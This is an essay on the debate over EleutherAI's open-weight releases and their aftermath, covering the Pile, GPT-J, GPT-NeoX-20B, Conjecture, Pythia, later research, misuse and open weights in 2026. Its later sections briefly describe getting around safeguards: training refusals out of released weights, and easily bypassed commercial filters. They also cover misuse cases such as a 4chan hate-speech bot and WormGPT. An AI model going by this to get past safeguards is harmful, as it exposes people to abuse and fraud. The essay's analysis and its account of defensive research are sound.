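Gao and colleagues had accepted in the Pile paper that the dataset could bring forward the arrival of powerful AI, and they offered three responses to people who feared this. First, competition and curiosity make a technology very hard, perhaps impossible, to halt. Second, researchers can solve alignment only by building and testing systems and learning from "(hopefully non-existential) failure". Third, models will have to be able to read morally objectionable text without adopting its views, so developers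 should not rely on removing it from the training data.

None of these responses shows that the speed of progress is unimportant. Even if nobody can stop a technology, its arrival may still be delayed, and a few extra years might be what alignment researchers need. The second response is a good reason to experiment but a weaker reason to give everyone the materials. The third is about offensive text, which has little to do with speed. Gao and colleagues hoped that documenting the dataset thoroughly would at least encourage others to be careful.

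### The case for caution

Critics worried mainly that GPT-NeoX-20B would bring more people into the field, and less about what OpenAI or Google could learn from it. People who work with open models improve the methods and gain skills. As *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out, large companies can then adopt the improvements, hire the people and apply both with far more computing power. Gao and Ben Wang, for example, left for OpenAI. A release also creates a market, as GooseAI's paid service for GPT-NeoX-20B showed. New customers attract investors and imitators, who put more pressure on the leading companies to move faster, even if those companies never look at the model.

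The 2023 paper also counts access for safety researchers as a benefit of openness. It proposes treating faster progress as a benefit only if openness speeds up useful work more than it increases the risk of harm. EleutherAI made this kind of argument but had measured neither effect.

Some of the disagreement took place on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. A defender of EleutherAI argued in 2022 that its models were too far behind the leaders to speed up dangerous AI by much, and that alignment research that would carry over to advanced systems probably required large language models. A critic agreed that the release would help safety research, but replied that researchers with no interest in safety would get exactly the same access. The critic also asked how far the group should go in opening up closed models for the sake of alignment.

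The question is hard to answer with a rule that allows a group to release models as long as it stays behind the leading developers. Those developers keep advancing, so a group that stays two years behind them will publish more powerful models every year. If a company eventually trains a dangerous model, the rule could permit a copy of it two years later. EleutherAI's other condition, that models of the same size had not yet caused a catastrophe, offers some protection, but only if the danger becomes visible before the copy comes out.

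Another objection was that a successful project becomes difficult to stop. A commenter sympathetic to EleutherAI asked what its leaders could have done once the work was going well, and whether they should have deleted the server or told people who had worked for months that the group would not publish after all. A critic answered that such pressures were a general way people end up contributing to a catastrophe. In 2019 Leahy could withhold his own model by writing a blog post. But in January 2021 EleutherAI promised CoreWeave that it would publish the weights of a model it had not yet trained, which made it much harder for the group to reconsider once it knew what the model could do.

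Clark, who had tried to talk Leahy out of publishing in 2019, had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic by mid-2021. In *Import AI 253*, a June 2021 issue of his newsletter, he treated GPT-J as a sign of a "multi-polar" world in which more and more groups would decide for themselves how to release AI. He did not necessarily agree with all of EleutherAI's arguments, but he was glad the group had published them for others to judge.

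He was more puzzled by Google, which had provided the chips for GPT-J without publicly acknowledging its role. He asked whether Google wanted such models to spread across the internet, and who there had approved it. His question also bears on the claim that release was inevitable, because the volunteers could not have trained GPT-J without a large supplier of computing power, and Google could have refused or attached conditions. EleutherAI might then have gone elsewhere, as it did for GPT-NeoX-20B, but few companies could lend an unpaid group so many chips.

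### Conjecture and selective secrecy

In March 2022, a month after the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, Leahy, Sid Black and others founded Conjecture. They expected powerful AI to arrive soon and wanted paid staff who could work on alignment full-time, including its tedious parts. They also wanted to be able to keep dangerous findings private, which was impossible on a public server.

Conjecture kept its research private by default. Its rules, published in July 2022, divided information into three levels: secret, for a few named people; private, for a defined group; and public. The company feared that alignment researchers might discover ways to make AI more powerful while trying to understand it, and that publishing everything could speed up the development they were worried about.

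This policy is compatible with the argument for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI held that the model gave the leading companies almost nothing they lacked. An original finding might give them something new, and it would stay secret longer because other people would not already know how to reproduce it. But outsiders could not check research they had not seen, so they had to trust Conjecture's judgement about both its results and the danger of publishing them.

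Some critics doubted that people who feared a race to build AI should start a for-profit company. Defenders replied that the founders had consulted others in the field beforehand and that much of the staff worked on alignment. Conjecture studied interpretability and new ways of describing how language models behave, and it funded an incubator for alignment researchers. From 2023 it concentrated on what it called cognitive emulation, an attempt to build AI that reasons in humanlike steps so that people can follow its work and predict its limits.

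Leahy's public position changed between 2021 and 2023. In early 2021 he told VentureBeat that models would keep growing as long as growth improved their performance, and that "there isn't really anything that can be done about it". In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Later that year he campaigned for governments to impose a pause on the development of AI that matches human abilities in all areas.

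He had considered advanced AI dangerous all along, but he changed his mind about whether anyone could hold it back. The case for release in 2021 had relied heavily on the claim that restraint was futile, which is hard to reconcile with campaigning for governments to stop companies from training larger models. He could hold his new position without regretting the release of GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B, since both were far weaker than GPT-4, but it removed one of the main reasons for publishing anything near the frontier.

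In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end. He became US director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised. The non-profit campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI far more capable than people.

### Openness as a principle

In her 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Stella Biderman made a broader argument for openness, about who gets to examine a technology that affects everyone. Anyone can search the training data of EleutherAI's models to see whether it includes their writing, whether a model is repeating text from the data, or what biases it might have learned. With a closed model, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to reveal. Biderman said companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested the limits of their models, and she did not consider company-approved auditors an adequate substitute.

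Biderman also disputed that closed models were safer. She thought the filters on commercial models were easy to get around and did more to make the models look safe than to make them safe. Developers also could not foresee every setting in which people would use a model. A hospital or a school needs to know a model's limits and biases to judge whether it suits the purpose, and she thought full information about the model would usually help more than a single set of rules from its developer.

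Secrecy also hindered scientific research. Google developed Minerva, a language model for mathematics, in 2022, but mathematicians could not use it. Academics who helped Google build a related system, Baldur, lost access to it when the project ended. Biderman asked the government to fund computing power for public research, because permission to study large models is of little use to a university that cannot afford to train or run them.

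Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at EleutherAI, shared the view that a few companies should not be the only ones to study or govern AI. She was also much less worried than Leahy about AI escaping human control. In a 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she argued that alignment researchers learn by testing their ideas on capable models, and that developers can inspect and adjust every part of an AI system, an advantage they don't have with a human brain. Someone who accepts this has less reason to fear publishing weights and more reason to worry about who controls the technology.

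The GPT-NeoX-20B paper made both arguments for openness. It said the release was justified by the particular circumstances, but it also objected that a few organisations controlled large models and made meaningful independent evaluation impossible. For a model well behind the leaders, both arguments support release. For the most powerful model in the world, the safety argument of 2021 becomes a reason to withhold it, because nobody knows what it can do. The argument from principle becomes stronger, because the public has the most to lose if only the developer can examine the model.

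Biderman's argument leaves open how much access outsiders need. Regulators could require companies to disclose their training data and test results without publishing the weights, and independent researchers could study a powerful model on its owner's computers. These measures would meet some of her demands, and the developer could still withdraw access. But the developer or its regulator would decide which researchers get access.

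## What later evidence says about the dispute

### What researchers did with the models

EleutherAI released its models partly so that outsiders could do safety research on them. In the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, Black and colleagues listed seven works on the limits and ethics of AI that earlier public models had made possible. Some did not depend on EleutherAI's work. One dates from 2020, before the group had released a model, and another is about datasets of images and captions. The list also includes two of the studies that best show what EleutherAI's models were useful for.

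Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text word for word, which is a problem if the passage contains somebody's phone number. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how often GPT-J and three smaller GPT-Neo models did this. They split passages from the Pile into a beginning and a 50-token continuation. They counted a continuation as memorised if the model, given the beginning and always choosing the most likely next token, reproduced it exactly.

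Researchers tested about 500,000 passages, choosing many that occur repeatedly in the Pile. GPT-J completed 33 per cent of them from 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent from 450. Across the four models, the share completed rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. To rule out good guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. It completed about 6 per cent, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40 per cent for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. They also estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1 per cent of the whole Pile. An earlier study of GPT-2, whose training text OpenAI had kept private, had identified only 600 memorised passages.

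Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, used the Pile to ask whether GPT-J could really do arithmetic. They counted how often each number occurs in the dataset, then asked the model questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" Their measure was

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

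With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36 per cent of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the numbers most common in its training data than on the rarest. For addition it got 88 per cent right, with a gap of 17 points. A model that had learned the method should multiply by 23 about as well as by 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. The correlation may overstate the role of frequency, since round numbers such as 10 and 20 are probably both common and easy to multiply. Still, the correlation is a good reason to distrust arithmetic scores when outsiders cannot search the training data, as with GPT-3.

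Both studies depended more on the training data than on the weights. The researchers used only the models' outputs, which they could in principle have bought through an API, although Carlini's group needed a great many. But OpenAI did not sell or share its training text.

Research on a model's internals needs the weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model normally and recorded its internal values, then added noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle" so that the model usually lost the answer. They then repeated the noisy run but restored the original values at one point in the model. If "Seattle" came back, that point mattered for recalling the fact. Restoring the values of feed-forward steps in the middle layers had a large effect,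 especially at the last token of the subject's name.

Meng and colleagues tested this by rewriting facts. They treated a matrix of weights, W, as a memory that returns a stored value for each key, and changed it as follows:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here k is the key for the subject, C summarises the keys found in ordinary text, and Λ is a correction chosen so that the new matrix returns the desired value for k while disturbing other memories as little as possible. The researchers tested this on GPT-J with 2,000 false facts. The edited model rated the new answer more likely than the true one in 99.9 per cent of cases, and in 99.1 per cent when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects, it still rated the correct answer more likely 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83.0 per cent before the edit. Ordinary retraining on the new fact also worked almost every time, but the figure for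 similar subjects fell to 10.3 per cent.

GPT-J was useful for this study but hardly essential. Meng and colleagues did most of their analysis on the largest GPT-2, then used GPT-J to show that the editing method also worked on a model four times the size. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by Meng and others, used both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. After 10,000 facts were edited at once, GPT-J answered 96.7 per cent of the questions about them correctly, up from 26.4 per cent.

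Public weights also let other researchers check the inventors' explanation of why the edits worked, which was apparently wrong. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that the place where a fact seemed to be stored did not predict where an edit would succeed. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

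Three of the four researchers on that paper worked at Google, as did the whole memorisation team, and Google had larger models of its own. EleutherAI had argued for release mainly on behalf of people outside such companies, but its models were also useful to researchers who worked for them, probably because anyone could repeat the results.

These studies bear on privacy, reliability and interpretability. None of them showed how to control an AI system more capable than people, the problem that worried many of EleutherAI's members most.

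### The members' own research, and Pythia

Some members worked on that problem directly. In 2021 Leo Gao published *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, about a weakness of training models to imitate people. That year he and three others also published *A preliminary exploration into factored cognition with language models*, about splitting hard questions into easier ones. The server hosted an interpretability reading group, which invited researchers to present their papers, and a version of the researcher Richard Ngo's introductory alignment course. Members also won prizes and honourable mentions in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its training might reward a different answer.

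Much of this was theory and education, which did not require a new 20-billion-parameter model. In early 2022 Stella Biderman and two others developed the tuned lens, a tool for reading a model's developing prediction at each layer. Work on it then stalled until Nora Belrose took it up. According to EleutherAI, the departures to Conjecture and OpenAI left the group poorly placed to do alignment research beyond interpretability.

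The response to GPT-NeoX-20B gave less support to the case for release. EleutherAI had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and offered the whole series to anyone who wanted to study how a large model learns. About a year later, it had received no serious requests. Carlini and colleagues left the finished model out of their study because its tokenizer and training setup differed from those of the smaller models, which prevented a clean comparison.

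EleutherAI did much better with Pythia, which it released on 16 December 2022. Within a week, two papers had cited the models and a dozen people had written to say how pleased they were. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained one model of each size on the original Pile and the other on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each set, it trained all the models on the same text in the same order. It also published 154 checkpoints for each model and a tool that shows exactly which text had been used by any point in training.

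Pythia made new kinds of experiment possible. Razeghi's group could see that GPT-J did better at arithmetic with numbers that were common in its training data, but not when during training this began. With Pythia, Biderman and colleagues found that a similar effect appeared only after 65,000 steps, 45 per cent of the way through training, and mostly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. They retrained models on the last part of the data after changing most masculine pronouns to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on one test. They also found that a passage's position in the training data made no difference to whether the model memorised it.

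Other researchers have kept building on the Pythia suite. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs so that researchers could tell real patterns from accidents of a single run. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) relied mainly on Pythia but also tested models from Meta, whose training text is not fully known to the public. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) used the smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, because individual weights are easier to examine in a small model.

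The largest Pythia model was smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B, so the suite's popularity weakens the argument that safety researchers needed large models above all. Many of them had more use for a well-documented family of models they could afford to run. Some effects appear only in larger models, as the result on word frequency shows, but that one was visible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The work on GPT-NeoX-20B was still useful, because the team trained Pythia with the same software and tokenizer.

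### Who could build a GPT-3

EleutherAI had also argued that withholding a model was pointless because almost anyone could build one. OpenAI itself estimated that imitators would need six months at most. EleutherAI released its 20-billion-parameter model about 20 months after OpenAI described GPT-3, and it never trained one with 175 billion.

The volunteers did not build a model the size of GPT-3 mainly because they lacked computing power. GPT-3 had required about five and a half times as much computation as GPT-NeoX-20B, which took 76 days to train on 96 GPUs at CoreWeave. At that pace, matching GPT-3 would have taken about 420 days, and the volunteers had already lost months to the chip shortage. By the time they finished the smaller model, better-funded groups were close to publishing full-sized ones.

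Meta announced OPT-175B in May 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta trained the model on 992 GPUs, ten times as many as EleutherAI had. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. Meta let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for the largest. In July, BigScience published BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, built with about €3 million of computing time from French state agencies.

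In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier found that DeepMind had produced Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, within seven months, while outsiders waited 23 months for access to the weights of a model as good as GPT-3. The 23-month figure may be too low because it counts OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3. OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of the tests Meta ran, but many people who used it found it much worse, and Cottier later said he would probably no longer call it a successful replication.

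OpenAI's estimate was thus nearly right for a rich competitor and badly wrong for volunteers. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company or independent group had built a comparable model on its own by September 2022. That undermines EleutherAI's claim that almost anyone could build such a model. The group also claimed that nobody could keep the technology from the most dangerous actors. If those are companies and governments, as the GPT-NeoX-20B paper argued, the evidence does not refute this claim, because large companies and governments could build their own models. Almost everyone else could get one only if somebody published the weights.

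The volunteers might have come closer to matching GPT-3 by training a smaller model on more text. Using a formula that DeepMind published in March 2022, Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters could predict text as well as GPT-3 if it were trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. This would have taken less than twice the computation of the GPT-NeoX-20B run, but about three and a half times as much text as the Pile contains.

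### Whether the releases sped up other developers

Cottier also estimated how much different publications had sped up later work. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the ranges in the table are his 90 per cent confidence intervals.

| What was, or might have been, public | Estimated effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training code for GPT-3 (kept private) | GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner | 1 to 6 months |
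| The same code | OPT-175B two weeks sooner | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large enough dataset and the code to prepare one (not available) | GPT-NeoX-20B four weeks sooner | 1 to 10 weeks |
| OpenAI's training settings for GPT-3 (published) | GPT-NeoX-20B two weeks sooner | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Knowledge that GPT-3 existed | DeepMind's and Google's work on larger models six months sooner | 1 to 18 months |

The first four rows concern how much OpenAI's choices helped or slowed its imitators, not whether EleutherAI's own releases would speed up the leading companies, as its critics feared. Cottier offered only rough bounds on that effect. He was 90 per cent confident that the training code for GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM would bring forward those companies' next models by no more than a month, since they already had their own code. The last row gives some support to EleutherAI's claim that OpenAI's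 paper had done most of the damage, but not to a figure close to 99 per cent.

The Pile is the strongest evidence that EleutherAI helped large developers. AI21 Labs trained Jurassic-1 on the dataset but had not said so publicly. EleutherAI's researchers found out by using the company's API to get the model to reproduce passages from its training data, a weakness that Carlini's group was also studying.

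Other developers also used the dataset. Biderman and colleagues name Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model by Microsoft and Nvidia, and WuDao, a Chinese model. Zhang and colleagues used eight of the Pile's 22 sources for OPT-175B. They rejected the rest because some had made training unstable and others seemed unsuitable, and they complained that the Pile was full of duplicates.

Several developers of models at least as large as GPT-3 used the Pile within about 18 months of its release. It probably did not save them much time. Cottier thought it might have sped up OPT-175B by more than a week, but was unsure, and companies of this size could have assembled their own text. The critics were right that larger developers would use EleutherAI's work, but the available estimates put the effect at weeks rather than years.

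### Misuse

The best-known misuse of GPT-J came in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, retrained the model on several years of posts from a 4chan board notorious for racism. He then used bots running the model to post thousands of messages there within days, before revealing what he had done. He also published the weights on Hugging Face, which soon blocked downloads, and hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning the experiment. The board already contained a lot of abuse, and nobody seems to have measured any lasting effect from the bots. But the episode showed how easily one person could turn a general model into a source of hate speech, and Hugging Face could do nothing about copies that people had already downloaded.

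In 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a program reportedly based on GPT-J that its seller advertised to criminals for writing fraudulent emails. The number of people who lost money because of it is unknown. The same year, a Belgian man took his own life after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai, and his widow blamed the chatbot. Chai's developers had built the chatbot on GPT-J. One of the company's founders said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because the company itself had trained the chatbot to be more emotional and engaging.

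The known cases of misuse are few compared with the more than 100 million downloads of EleutherAI's models, but others may have gone undetected. The owner of an API can search its logs for fraud or propaganda, whereas nobody keeps such records for a model that runs on a private computer. A spammer who used GPT-J competently would leave little trace. None of the known cases came near the catastrophe that the group had judged impossible for models of this size.

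### Open weights in 2026

The 2021 argument for release relied on the fact that GPT-3 had been in use for a year without a catastrophe. By late 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months, and both were far more capable than anything EleutherAI had released. A rule that permits release once a closed model of the same ability has proved harmless now leaves about four months to discover any harm. Some dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, might take much longer to appear.

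EleutherAI has responded by looking for ways to make open models safer before release. Ordinary safeguards teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere instead filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models did no worse on unrelated tests, and they resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. However, they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a model with a search engine might recover much of what the filter had removed.

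In the Pile paper, Gao and colleagues had argued against relying on such filtering, but they were writing about offensive views. Laboratory know-how is different because few users need it and a model not trained on it cannot easily work it out.
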